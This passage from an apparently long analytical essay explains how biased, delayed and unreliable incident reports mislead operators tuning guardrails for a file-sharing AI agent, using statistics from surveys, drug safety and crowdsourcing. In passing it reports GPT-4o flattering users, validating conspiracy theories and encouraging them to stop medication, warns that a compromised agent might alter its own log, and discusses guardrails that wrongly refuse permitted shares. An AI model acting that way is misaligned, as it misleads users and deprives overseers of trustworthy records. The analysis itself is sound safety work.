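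Waiting for more reports doesn't change any of these three terms. After a year at the same rates, the operator has 240 reports from 12,000 shares, *f* is still 0.02, and the error is still 96 percentage points. Encouraging people to report more leaks doesn't reduce the error either. If they reported all 40, *f* would double and the square root would fall to 4.9, but the correlation would rise to 1. The error would still be 96 points because the reports would still include no proper shares.

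More reports shrink the usual margin of error without correcting the bias, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox. In the version where one proper share in a thousand is reported, a month's 21 reports give the broad rule an estimated accuracy of 95%, plus or minus 9 points. A year's 252 reports narrow the margin to less than 3 points, but the estimate is still 95% when the correct figure is 4%.

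Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. The late polls combined might have included about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters. Using a large survey, Meng estimated that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and telling a pollster one's preference was about −0.005. This means the response rate was only about a tenth of a percentage point lower among Trump supporters than among other voters. But because just 1% of people responded, that small difference made the 2.3 million answers no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

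The office's reports do even worse by this measure. Their squared error is 24 times the average squared error from checking a single random share. The single share does better because it will be proper 96% of the time, and an operator who then concluded that no shares are improper would be wrong by only 4 percentage points.

Data with non-random gaps can still be accurate if they cover most of the population. Meng compares a 1% survey in which 60% of people respond with administrative records that cover 80% of the population, and finds that the correlation *ρ* can be about 26 times as large in the records before they become less accurate than the survey. A monitor that correctly recorded the outcome of four shares in five might therefore be very useful even if its gaps were not random. An inbox that covers 2% of shares does not have this advantage. The operator also cannot estimate *ρ* from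 the inbox alone, because it contains only reported cases, and would need outside information such as an audit sample.

### Complaints about refusals and silence about leaks

So far the agent has had no rule about contractors, and the reports have made a strict rule look better than it is. Once a rule is in force, the bias can reverse. Suppose the operator adopts the narrow rule, and in a month the agent refuses 50 shares, of which 38 were improper and 12 were proper. Of the people who sent the 12 proper files, 9 complain, while nobody reports the 38 correct refusals. If the operator then considers a rule that would allow these shares again, all 9 reports count in its favor, although it would be right in only 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%.

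In both situations the reports count against the system's current behavior, because people report its mistakes and not its successes. An operator who followed the reports without correcting for this bias could adopt a rule after a leak, drop it after a month of complaints and adopt it again after the next leak. VEPA, the guardrail that suspends a rule when later feedback contradicts it too often, could produce the same cycle if the feedback consisted mainly of complaints.

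False refusals also tend to be reported more often than false allows. Someone whose file the agent refuses to send knows at once, and knows which system to blame. When the agent sends a client's price list to the wrong designer, the client is harmed but may never find out. Suppose that in one month the guardrail makes 20 false refusals and 20 false allows, and people report 75% of the refusals but only 10% of the leaks. The operator receives 15 complaints that the guardrail is too strict and 2 that it is too lax. An operator who treated those counts as representative would loosen the rules, and would receive few reports of the extra leaks that followed.

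Several findings fit this account. The hospital figures show that people can overlook harm when it resembles the normal course of events. OpenAI did not learn of three of the June incidents it later disclosed until August or September, whereas a user would have noticed a refusal within seconds. Successful refusals also rarely appear in public records. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that work, and the sources for 390 of the 487 records in their registry do not describe how the controls performed.

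But other evidence suggests that leaks may be more likely to be reported than false refusals. The general-practice studies suggest that people are readier to report serious events, and a leak is usually more serious than a delayed file. Someone who runs into a false refusal may also email the file instead and never mention the problem. And users sometimes report a system for being too accommodating. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o validate conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later.

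Which effect is stronger probably depends on the reporting channel. Feedback from the agent's own users is likely to make rules more permissive, especially when the harm falls on others. News stories and public databases push rules towards strictness, since they collect harms and would rarely include a refused invoice. None of these studies measured both reporting rates for the same guardrail, so an operator should not assume a direction without checking.

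### What an incident registry's percentages measure

Kumar and colleagues' registry shows how selection can produce a pattern that looks like a safety finding. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 40%. Almost half of that rise comes from a single independent security research site. None of its 75 records involved real harm, so removing only those records raises the share to 31%.

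The interval of 20% to 29% around the 24% was calculated as if each record were independent. When the team instead resampled all the records from each website together, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%.

The choice of sources also affects comparisons within the registry. The team labelled each record by how independently the system had acted, from assistants that respond to a person's requests up to fully autonomous systems. The share of records with real harm rises steeply with autonomy. In the table below, "field events" combines attacks in the field and failures without an attacker, and "research disclosures" combines vulnerability reports and research demonstrations.

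| How the system acted | Records with real harm | Among field events | Among research disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| With a person's approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The mix of disclosure types can explain why the overall percentage of records involving real harm rises so steeply with autonomy. Nearly all field events involve real harm and almost no research disclosures do, whatever the level of autonomy. More than half of the records on fully autonomous systems are field events, compared with 8% of those on assistants and on systems that needed approval. When the team gave all four groups in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares involving real harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the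 table's order, and the steep rise disappeared. An operator who saw only the overall percentages might conclude that requiring a person's approval cuts the risk of harm from 54% to 8%, and write a rule on that basis.

Approval could still be preventing a great deal of harm without leaving any trace in the registry, because when a person refuses to approve a dangerous action, no harm occurs and probably nobody files a record. The adjusted figure for systems that needed approval also rests on very few field events. The registry therefore can't show whether a rule requiring approval would work.

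### Publicity, delay and growing use

Reporting rates also change over time, so it is hard to tell from a rising count whether a system has become worse. If the office receives 32 reports one month instead of the usual 20, at least three different changes could have caused the increase.

| What changed | Shares | Leaks | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the usual month) | 1,000 | 40 | 50% | 20 |
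| The agent makes more mistakes | 1,000 | 64 | 50% | 32 |
| People use the agent more | 1,600 | 64 | 50% | 32 |
| A leak makes the news | 1,000 | 40 | 80% | 32 |

Only the agent's extra mistakes are a sign that it has become less reliable. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations with methods that health agencies use to track epidemics. Their procedure corrects incident counts for late reports, divides the counts by a measure of use where one exists, and adjusts for media attention. It then assigns each month to one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control.

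The team checked the result using data on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles they drive. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press, recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. The phases derived from them matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Shifting one series by a few months to allow for slow reporting barely helped.

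Publicity explains at most part of the mismatch, because the database also includes incidents outside California and Teslas with a human supervising. Even so, the comparison is discouraging for anyone hoping to track a system's safety through news reports. Abraham and colleagues conclude that no such procedure is adequate by itself and that experts who know how companies are using the technology have to interpret the output.

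In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions in the state's records fell to almost nothing, but the standardised measure of incidents in the AI Incident Database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The team attributes this rise to media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, so it illustrates the effect of publicity more than it proves it. An operator could easily see a similar rise in reports after disabling a feature that had caused a well-known leak, as colleagues searched their old files and reported what they found.

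Publicity also affects which kinds of failure people report. GPT-4o's flattery affected nearly everyone, and users could make a funny or alarming post about it in seconds. As Dai and colleagues point out, a serious flaw that affects a small group of users and doesn't fit into a popular post could go unnoticed. Rules based on online complaints will therefore tend to neglect people with unusual needs.

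Delay creates the opposite illusion, because the most recent period always seems to have fewer failures than it had. Reports on self-driving cars reached the AI Incident Database an average of 170 days after the event, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. The delay curve Abraham and colleagues fitted for the cars implies that about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days and 74% within 90. If the office's reports followed that curve, a group of leaks that would eventually produce 20 reports would have produced only about 12 after 30 days. An operator who had just released a new rule and compared those 12 reports with a complete count of 20 from an earlier month would credit the rule with a 40% reduction in leaks even if it had no effect.

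The standard correction divides the recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now, so 12/0.59 recovers about 20. This works only if reporting delays stay the same. If a news story prompted people to report sooner, the corrected figure would be too high, because the operator would be adding an allowance for reports that had already arrived.

Growing use is the easiest of these effects to correct for, if someone has measured it. Abraham and colleagues studied a decade in which testing of self-driving cars grew roughly a hundredfold. During the four years with mileage data, the monthly number of incidents stayed about level while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The team infers that more driving, not worse driving, explains the number of incidents. This inference is reasonable but weakly supported, because the fall could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27)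 and the incidents came from many places while the miles came only from California.

Nobody has a count of deepfake use, so the team substituted the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is a poor measure of how many people make deepfakes and a worse one of how many do so to commit fraud. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes that registries publish the number of systems in use, the hours they spend on tasks or the number of times they call a tool, and that incident narratives be used only to classify causes until then. An operator is better placed, because the agent's log already contains the number of shares. With that number, the operator can rule out growing use as the reason for 32 reports, but still cannot tell whether the agent became less reliable or colleagues became more attentive.

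## Weighing reporters who differ in reliability

Unequal reporting distorts a rule's apparent accuracy even when every report is correct. Some reports are also wrong, and some reporters are wrong more often than others. An operator who gets more reports than anyone can check must therefore decide how much weight to give each reporter's reports.

### Four ways a report can be wrong

Honest mistakes are the easiest errors to deal with. For example, someone might report that a client's file went to a designer without a confidentiality agreement, not knowing that the designer signed one last year. People usually make such mistakes independently, so if several people judge the same incident separately, the others tend to outvote whoever is mistaken. If five people are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

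A report can also describe a real leak but name the wrong cause. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a failure may originate in the data an agent received, a malicious tool, faulty communication between agents or the agent's deployment. People who examine the same leak have the same clues and tend to make the same wrong guess, so extra reports may only make that guess look better supported. Doctors face this problem when a patient taking several medicines has a reaction. They have scoring tools for judging which medicine caused it, but *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* warns that these tools have significant limitations.

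Some reports present a preference as a safety failure. Suppose an account manager believes that freelancers should never see clients' files and reports a leak whenever someone shares one with them, although the company allows it. These reports all rest on the same belief, so collecting more of them doesn't correct the error. Reports from colleagues with other preferences may offset it, but not if most of the office agrees with the manager. In that case the company may want to change its policy, but whoever is responsible for the policy should make that decision instead of letting the number of complaints determine it.

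Deliberate falsehoods don't average out either. They all push in the direction that suits their author, who can always write more.

Only honest mistakes average out, and only if several people judge the same case. Most incidents have a single report, so honest mistakes instead pull a rule's measured accuracy towards 50%, by an amount the operator can calculate.

### Correcting for random mistakes

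Call each judgement that a share was proper or improper a label. If a share *f* of the labels is wrong at random, a rule with accuracy *a* will agree with the labels at this rate:

agreement = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The first term covers cases in which the rule and the label are both right, and the second covers cases in which both are wrong and therefore agree. If the rule is 90% accurate and 20% of the labels are wrong, agreement is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. Even a perfect rule would agree with only 80% of these labels. An operator who required 85% agreement would therefore tend to reject every rule, and collecting more reports would make the rejection more certain. Nguyen and colleagues tested their guardrail with one label in ten flipped, so a perfect guardrail would have agreed with 90% of the labels.

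Solving the equation for *a* gives the correction:

*a* = (agreement − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*)

This works as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but it depends heavily on *f*. The table shows what an operator would conclude from 74% agreement.

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Calculated rule accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 15% | 84% |
| 20% (the true value) | 90% |
| 25% | 98% |
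| 30% | 110% |

Overestimating *f*, the share of wrong labels, is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it makes a mediocre rule look excellent. An impossible result such as 110% at least shows that something is wrong. In the long run, agreement can't exceed 1 − *f*, so agreement of 74% means that at most about 26% of the labels are wrong. A cautious operator would use the lowest plausible value of *f*.

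The correction also magnifies chance error, because it divides that error by 1 − 2*f*. With 50 labels, the standard error is 6.2 percentage points for the 74% and 10.3 for the corrected 90%. The operator needs about six times as many of these labels as error-free ones to measure the rule with the same precision.

A single value of *f* is misleading if people make one kind of mistake much more often than the other. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, discuss an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans but rejected only 1 of the 55 valid ones. It was wrong 39% of the time overall and approved 92 plans. The formula with a single *f* turns that 92% into a nonsensical 241%. The remedy is to use both error rates, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common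 a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (share approved − false-acceptance rate)/(1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate)

This gives (0.92 − 0.844)/(1 − 0.844 − 0.018), or 55%, which is correct. An account manager who calls every share with a freelancer a leak also raises many false alarms and misses almost no leaks.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

In that experiment, a separate program could check every plan. An operator often has no such check and knows only what different people said. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate anyway. They were working on medical records, where the patient's true answer may be unavailable. Their method relies on the fact that someone who keeps disagreeing with everyone else is probably unreliable. *DAiSEE*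 (2016), which used it to label video clips for boredom and confusion, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Take the most common answer for each case as provisionally correct.
2. Calculate how often each person disagrees with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to people with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose five colleagues each label the same ten shares. Ana and Ben agree on all ten. Cara disagrees with the other four on shares 1 to 3, Dan does on shares 4 to 6, and Eve does on shares 7 to 9. On share 10, Ana and Ben say "proper" and the other three say "improper", so the majority answer is "improper".

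Ana and Ben each disagree with the majority one time in ten, and the other three colleagues each disagree with it three times in ten. If we treat these disagreements as errors, the odds that a person is right are 9 to 1 for Ana and Ben and 7 to 3 for the others. If the colleagues make their mistakes independently, these odds multiply. Ana and Ben's votes for "proper" give 9 × 9 = 81, and the other three votes for "improper" give 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 12.7. The probability that share 10 was proper is therefore 81/(81 + 12.7), or 86%, even though the majority voted "improper". The second round recalculates the error rates from these probabilities.

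| | First round | Second round | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of Ana and of Ben | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Error rate of Cara, of Dan and of Eve | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| Probability that share 10 was proper | 86% | 99.9% | 100% |

This simplified version assumes that proper and improper shares are equally common and gives each person one error rate. The full method estimates how common each kind is and gives each person separate error rates for the two kinds, so it can account for someone who raises many false alarms but rarely misses a leak.

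Weighting people's answers by reliability doesn't always change the result. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) gives the conditions under which a simple majority vote is already optimal. For example, if one person is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time, the two should still prevail when they agree with each other and disagree with the first, because their combined odds are 16 to 1 and the first person's are 9 to 1. Weighting helps most when people's error patterns differ, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026).

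### Where the method fails

The last column of the table is suspect, because ten cases with no known answers can't establish that Ana never makes mistakes. The certainty comes from assuming that people err independently once the true answer is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption.

Copying breaks this assumption. Suppose Cara really is wrong on shares 1 to 3 and share 10, and Dan and Eve copy all her answers. Each of her four mistakes now wins by three votes to two. The method gives the three of them an error rate of 0%, and gives Ana and Ben, who were right every time, an error rate of 40%. Repeating the method doesn't correct this, because it now judges everyone against the copied answers.

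People can share an error without copying, and so can AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 items, each of which 100 people had also labelled. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper measures this overlap with a standard formula:

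effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even when given the correct answers, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. An operator who runs several AI monitors should therefore not treat their agreement as strong confirmation. *JABER* (2026) notes that judges' errors can overlap more when they share prompts or evaluation criteria, as one company's monitors often do.

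Most reporters also send too few reports for their reliability to be estimated well. If someone's first three reports are all correct, their true error rate could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper limit). *Active Multi-Label Crowd Consensus* (2019) describes the usual pattern, in which most people label a few cases and some label many. In its tests, the accuracy of majority voting fell sharply when 30% of each person's labels were removed at random. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a partial remedy, which is to add a model's prediction for every case as if it came from another person. Each report then has something to be compared with, though the model makes errors too.

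Dawid and Skene's method can fail when reporters specialize. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares it with majority voting in two situations. When a few experts work among many people who answer carelessly, the method finds the experts, whereas in majority voting the careless people outvote them. But when each person is an expert in only one of two types of case, the method puts most of its weight on experts in one type and mislabels cases of the other. The second situation resembles an office where the finance team understands invoices and the account managers understand client files, so the operator there should estimate reliability separately for each type of case.

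The method fits an ordinary inbox even less well, because reporters choose their own cases and rarely report the same one. The operator also cannot count silence as a label of "proper", since it often means that nobody looked. The method is therefore better suited to reviewers who all label the same cases than to people who send in reports.

### When one person files most of the reports

Suppose the account manager sent 14 of the office's 20 reports and six other people sent one each. Each report concerns a different share, so there are no duplicates to merge. Dawid and Skene's method can't help either, because no two people judged the same share.

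The manager may handle most of the files that go to contractors and so see most of the leaks, in which case all 14 reports are real failures. But if the manager objects to freelancers on principle, there may be no failures among them. If the manager's reports are all right or all wrong together, their correlation is 1, and under the formula for effective votes they count as a single vote. With the other six, the operator has seven votes. If the correlation is 0.3, the manager's reports count as about three votes and the total is about nine.

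These totals assume that the operator reduces the manager's weight accordingly. If the operator instead weights all 20 reports equally, and the manager's reports are either all right or all wrong, the inbox is worth only about two independent votes, because one person's judgement carries 70% of the weight.

Checking the reports is better than guessing the correlation. A reviewer who doesn't know who sent them could check five of the 14, chosen at random. If all five are correct, the operator can be about 95% confident that at least nine of the 14 are. If most of the five are wrong in the same way, the errors probably come from a preference. With so few reports, the reviewer could check all of them. Formal weighting is worth the trouble only when that would take too long.

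Even if all 14 reports are correct, they describe one person's clients. If those clients mark their files and others don't, a rule based on these reports may depend on a mark that other files lack. The operator should look for supporting evidence from other people before extending the rule to the whole office.

### What different designs reward

Any system for weighting reporters encourages some kind of behaviour, and it isn't always accuracy.

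Weighting people by past accuracy seems the most direct approach. Samani and Atkeson recommend giving old results less weight, because a source's reliability can change. An AI monitor may need a fresh record after every model update. It is also hard to decide what counts as accurate. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated a system that raises or lowers each person's weight after comparing their answers with the weighted consensus. It barely improved on a simple majority, while Dawid and Skene's method did clearly better. Each person's vote helps form the consensus used to judge it, which rewards agreeing with colleagues and may partly explain the weak result.

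Seeded cases, which have known answers, avoid this. The operator mixes them into a reviewer's work and counts the mistakes. This rewards being right, but only about failures the operator already understands. Measuring accuracy precisely also takes many cases, since a reviewer who gets 18 of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 97%. The method doesn't work for people who report failures spontaneously, such as a client who discovers a leak, because the operator can't plant failures for them to find.

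Drug regulators can instead score a report by how much information it contains. *vigiGrade* (Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist, 2013) starts each report at 1 and multiplies by a penalty for each missing item. A missing time between treatment and reaction halves the score. A missing age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment multiplies it by 0.7 each, and five less important items by 0.9 each, so the lowest possible score is 0.07. The score doesn't depend on whether the drug caused the reaction, so a report that includes the dates isn't penalized even if they make the drug an unlikely cause. Of 3.3 million reports entered between 2007 and early 2012, only 13% scored above 0.8.

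Complete reports are easier to investigate, but they are not necessarily better evidence. Lee, Jokinen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Completeness of Adverse Event Reports as a Tool for Signal Detection*, weighted one company's reports by a completeness score and found no significant improvement in detecting drug risks. Completeness seems more useful when combined with other evidence. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's database of drug reactions, uses a ranking called vigiRank that also considers how recent the reports are and how many countries they come from. In *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, 6 of the 194 drug and reaction pairs that the ranking suggested for review (3.1%) proved to be real signals. The older method, based only on unusually frequent combinations, had found 19 in 1,592 (1.2%). The comparison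 rests on only six vigiRank successes and on reviews from different years.

Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, a national regulator can name an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has shown expertise in detecting illegal content and is independent of the platforms. Platforms must then handle its notices first, though they don't have to agree with them, and the regulator can withdraw the status if the organisation no longer meets the conditions. If someone frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" notices, Article 23 requires the platform to warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices there were, what share of the person's notices they made up, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended. This is a sensible model for an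 office because it doesn't penalise reporters for honest mistakes. Penalising every incorrect report would mostly discourage people from reporting.

Community Notes, the system that X uses to add context to misleading posts, rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's. The published algorithm models each rating like this:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

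The algorithm infers the viewpoints from which people tend to rate notes alike. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support, so its helpfulness score stays low. A note normally needs a score of at least 0.4 to appear publicly.

This design deals with preferences the most directly of the group. If account managers usually want more caution and project staff want files to move quickly, a rule that both support probably reflects more than one group's preference. But both groups can hold the same mistaken belief. Requiring agreement also blocks a correct report when only one group, perhaps the clients, can see the harm.

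### Coordinated and machine-written reports

Suppose a freelancer wants the office to stop using a rival and sends 14 false reports from 14 invented email addresses. Limiting each person's influence doesn't prevent this, because every address seems to belong to a different person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that AI agents are becoming better at writing convincing reports, and that attackers could flood a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents. It suggests, among other measures, linking each agent to a legally responsible person and asking reporters for a credential that proves they are human. Either would make it harder to invent reporters, but might discourage a client who wants to complain anonymously.

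Machine-written reports also weaken completeness scores. Filling in every field used to take effort and some knowledge of the event, but a language model can do it in seconds for an event that never happened. The operator's own records are harder to fake. A report about a share that doesn't appear in the agent's log is either mistaken or fabricated, and a program can easily check this. The check fails if an attacker can alter the log, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent might do so. People still need to check for false claims about real shares, but they can check a sample. If reviewers examine one report in five at random, a campaign of 14 false reports has only a 4% chance of avoiding every check.

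A real fault can cause a sudden burst of similar reports, so a burst alone does not prove a coordinated campaign. For example, thousands of people correctly complained about GPT-4o's flattery at about the same time.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated a targeted attack by corrupting 10% of the labels, only among cases of prompt injection. Their guardrail still scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that combines both kinds of wrong decision, compared with 0.81 for the best alternative. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because the score covers all types of case. An attacker would care only about the prompt injections, and the guardrail might have done much worse on those.

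### Rare reporters who are right

The main objection to weighting is that it can discount reports from people who notice problems others miss. Suppose only one employee works with payroll files and reports that the agent keeps sending them to the wrong manager. Colleagues who review the reports see an ordinary internal share and disagree. If reliability is estimated from agreement, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes as "a popularity contest for labels", the employee's estimated reliability falls and their next report counts for less.

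Scores that ignore agreement can have a similar effect. Bergvall and colleagues found that 24% of physicians' reports were well documented, but only 4% of those from patients and other people outside the health professions. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, found that patients and other non-professionals account for 41% of reports in the World Health Organization's database and 53% in the main US one, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines and reports that don't identify the type of reporter. Weighting reports by completeness would therefore reduce the influence of the largest group of reporters in both databases.

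One reply is that weighting every report equally isn't neutral either, because it gives the account manager 14 times as much influence as the payroll employee for sending more reports. Another is that the design of the system may explain much of the difference between groups. In Denmark and Norway, more than half of the reports from people outside the health professions were well documented, a higher share than among physicians' reports. That suggests improving the form before attributing poor reports to the people who fill it in.

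The operator can also use the weights only to decide how much a report counts as evidence for a rule, not whether anyone reads it. A report of serious harm can go straight to a reviewer, whoever sent it. New reporters can start near the office average. For example, if the operator begins each record with ten imaginary reports, eight of them correct, someone whose only real report was wrong would score 8 out of 11, or 73%, instead of zero.

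These measures help the payroll employee only if someone who understands payroll checks the reports. The operator should also check a random sample of reports from people with low weights. Otherwise nobody looks at the reports that would show a low weight was a mistake, and it can never be corrected.

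## Estimating what the reports leave out

Weighting reporters helps an operator judge the reports that arrive, but it gives no information about unreported failures or shares that went well. Several methods can supply some of this information. The easiest uses only the inbox, while more informative ones need the agent's log or a person to examine cases that nobody complained about.

### Comparing reports with one another

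The standard methods in drug safety, called disproportionality analysis, use only the reports, which are available sooner than figures on how many people took a medicine. If a drug accounts for 10% of all the reports in a database, it should also account for about 10% of the reports of liver damage. Regulators investigate when its share of the liver damage reports is much larger.

An office can do the same with its leaks. Suppose that in a year people report 240 files sent to the wrong contractor, and the operator sorts them by recipient and file type.

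| Reported leaks | Price lists | Other files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To designers | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| To other contractors | 18 | 180 | 198 |
| Total | 30 | 210 | 240 |

Of the 240 reports, 42 involve designers and 30 involve price lists. If the two were unrelated, the operator would expect 42 × 30/240 = 5.25 reports of price lists sent to designers. There are 12, or 2.3 times as many.

With small counts, a ratio like this can easily arise by chance. Drug safety researchers therefore use the information component (IC), which adds half a report to both numbers and takes the logarithm to base 2. An IC of 0 means that the count is as expected, and an IC of 1 means that it is about double. They then calculate IC025, the lower end of a 95% interval:

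IC = log₂((observed + 0.5)/(expected + 0.5))

IC025 = IC − 3.3/(observed + 0.5)^0.5 − 2/(observed + 0.5)^1.5

For the office, the IC is log₂(12.5/5.75) = 1.12 and IC025 is 1.12 − 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.14. In *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a combination counts as a potential signal if IC025 is above 0 and there are at least three reports, so this one qualifies. It would not have qualified after four months, with a third as many reports in every cell, because IC025 would have been −0.77, even though the IC would already have been 1.

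The US Food and Drug Administration has long used a related measure called EB05. A statistical model adjusts the ratio of actual to expected reports, moving ratios based on few reports towards values typical of the whole database. EB05 is the level that the adjusted ratio has a 95% probability of exceeding. The usual threshold is 2, or twice as many reports as expected. The office's combination would almost certainly fail this stricter test, because an IC025 of 0.14 corresponds to a ratio of only 1.1.

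Disproportionality analysis still works under some kinds of reporting bias. If people are twice as likely to report leaks to designers as other leaks, regardless of the file, every count in the designers' row doubles and the proportions within the row stay the same. The method goes wrong when people are especially likely to report one combination of recipient and file, for example because the whole office was talking last month about a price list sent to a designer.

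A signal can also be genuine but harmless. Designers lay out price lists, so they probably receive more of them than other contractors do, and the 12 leaks may be normal for that volume. The ratio also depends on the other reports in the inbox. If 120 more reports arrived about other files sent to other contractors, the expected count would fall to 3.5 and the ratio would rise from 2.3 to 3.4, even though nothing about designers had changed. And if the agent began leaking every kind of file twice as often, all the cells would double and the ratio would stay the same.

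In *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) measured how often such signals are correct. They applied the IC025 test to reports up to the end of 2019 on 69 drugs approved in the US in 2015 and 2016, and checked which side effects the regulator later added to the drugs' labels. The test flagged 50% of the side effects that were added, only twice the 25% rate for drug and side-effect combinations that weren't. If one combination in 20 were real, about one signal in ten would be correct. The yield in routine use can be lower still, as in the World Health Organization's database, where it was 1.2%.

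The team also tried using evidence from medically similar side effects when assessing each one. This raised the share of real side effects flagged to 57% and found them five months sooner on average, but it also raised the share of false alarms to 32%. An operator who pools "wrong designer" and "wrong photographer" into one category would face the same trade-off. With or without pooling, a disproportionality signal justifies reading those 12 reports closely, but it is weak evidence for adopting a rule.

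### Comparing reports with use

Unlike most drug databases, the agent's log shows how often each failure could have happened. Suppose designers received 1,200 of the year's 12,000 shares. They account for 10% of shares but 17.5% of reported leaks, which is 1.75 times as high. The agent may make more mistakes with designers, or people may report those mistakes more readily.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, found a way to limit the second explanation. They define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. It includes mistaken reports, so it can exceed 1. An operator rarely knows this ratio, but may be able to put a limit on how much it differs between groups. The argument has four steps:

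1. A group's share of reports divided by its share of use equals its chance of producing a report divided by the average chance. For designers this is 17.5%/10% = 1.75.
2. A group's chance of producing a report equals its failure rate multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio.
3. So 1.75 equals the group's relative risk (its failure rate divided by the average one) multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio divided by the average ratio.
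4. If the group over-reports by at most 25%, that last factor is at most 1.25, and the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4.

Designers' files therefore go wrong at least 40% more often than average, unless people over-report these leaks by more than 25%. If people over-report them by 75%, the designers' failure rate could be average. Because of chance error, 42 reports out of 240 are also compatible with a long-run share as low as 13%, which could put the designers' failure rate only about 5% above average.

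Dai and colleagues tested the idea on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated each group's share of vaccinations, and replayed the US reports from 2021 in order. After every report, they checked whether any group was over-represented, using tests that allow for repeated checking. They tried three tests, each with three thresholds: a group's share of reports had to be more than 2, 2.5 or 3 times its share of vaccinations.

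Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The earliest did so after 34 reports, received by 22 February, and the latest after 111, received by 20 April. The versions flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May or June, after 241 to 612 reports, but 12- to 15-year-olds could not get the vaccine until May. Later studies with more data confirmed the risk to young men. The team already knew to look for myocarditis, and someone watching hundreds of conditions would have needed stronger evidence to avoid false alarms.

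Their second experiment shows what happens when the assumption about reporting fails. They took 183,000 mortgage refusals by three large US lenders in 2019 and simulated which applicants would complain. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. In one simulation, applicants with the worst finances complained most, and one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. With a threshold of 1.6, the fastest test raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the average true relative risk of the groups it flagged was only 1.05. A more cautious test needed 1,688 reports and found groups with an average relative risk of 1.71.

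The method can help an operator decide where to look or which condition to put in a rule. It can't estimate the overall failure rate, because doubling every group's failures would leave each group's share of the total unchanged.

### Drawing an audit sample

To find out how often the agent is right, someone has to check shares that nobody reported. If a reviewer draws 60 of the month's 1,000 shares at random from the log and spends five minutes checking each one, the review takes five hours. Since 40 of the 1,000 are improper, the sample will contain 2.4 improper shares on average.

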